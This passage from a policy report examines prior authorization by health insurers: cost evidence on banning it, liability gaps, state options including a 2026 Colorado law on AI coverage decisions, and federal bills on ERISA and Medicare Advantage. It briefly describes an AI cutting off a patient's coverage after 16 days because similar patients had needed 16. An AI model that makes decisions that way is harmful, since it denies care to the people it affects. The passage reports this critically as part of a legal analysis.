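The evidence on cost does not clearly favor a ban. Garden-Monheit and Freer point out that Medicare Advantage, which uses prior authorization heavily, cost taxpayers 22 percent more per patient in 2024 than traditional Medicare, which hardly uses it. But that figure measures what the government pays the plans, and a plan can refuse a great deal of care and still be overpaid. A 2023 study of Medicare drug plans found that prior authorization saved $96 a year per person and required $10 in paperwork. Garden-Monheit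 and Freer consider the $10 far too low, but it would have to be nearly ten times higher to cancel the savings. However, the study could not reliably measure harm to patients' health.

A ban would leave open who is liable when an independent reviewer is wrong. The hip-fracture patient's reviewer would have no financial reason to send her home, but she would still have no one to sue if the reviewer misread the notes and federal law protected the contractor.

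### What states can do now and what needs Congress

States can apply any of the damages rules to people who buy their own policies, and to some extent to government employees and members of private Medicaid plans. California could make insurers liable for their contractors' acts by amending section 1371.25. Any state could declare software a product, although vendors would still argue that federal law protects them in suits over employer plans and Medicare Advantage.

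States have more freedom with fines, audits and doctors' licenses. They can regulate insurers that sell coverage to employers, but not employers that pay claims themselves. Medical boards can already investigate reviewers, even for denials under employer plans. The boards' federation accepts that wider reform would require working with insurance regulators, according to Hooper Lundy.

A new Colorado law, the General Assembly's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026), requires AI to base its decisions on the patient's own clinical history and not on group data alone, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*. An insurer that ended coverage after 16 days because similar patients had needed 16 would seem to break that rule. Where a patient can already sue for careless review, the violation could help her prove carelessness.

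Only Congress can let most patients with private employer coverage recover damages, because that requires changing ERISA's list of remedies. Congress came close with a Patients' Bill of Rights, championed from 1997 by Representative John Dingell and Senators Tom Daschle and Ted Kennedy. The bill would have addressed the lack of damages, which Kennedy called a "license to maim and kill". According to an opinion article in The Hill, it failed amid President Clinton's impeachment and fears of higher premiums and frivolous suits.

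In March 2026, a House committee voted 19 to 13, along party lines, for a bill that would make it harder for workers to sue the people who run their benefit plans (Bloomberg Law, *House Panel Passes Bill to Raise Bar for Benefit Plan Suits*, 2026). If enacted, it would make new suits like the one against Cigna harder to bring. The summaries of the four Democratic bills from July mention no damages for injured patients.

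Medicare Advantage would need a separate change to its preemption clause. The bill that has moved furthest there is the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act. It would standardize prior authorization and make plans report their denial rates to the government, and the House Ways and Means Committee has approved it, according to the American Medical Association's *With bipartisan support, panel eyes end of abusive prior authorization* (2026). Those figures would help regulators set fines, but the hip-fracture patient would still have no claim for her fall.
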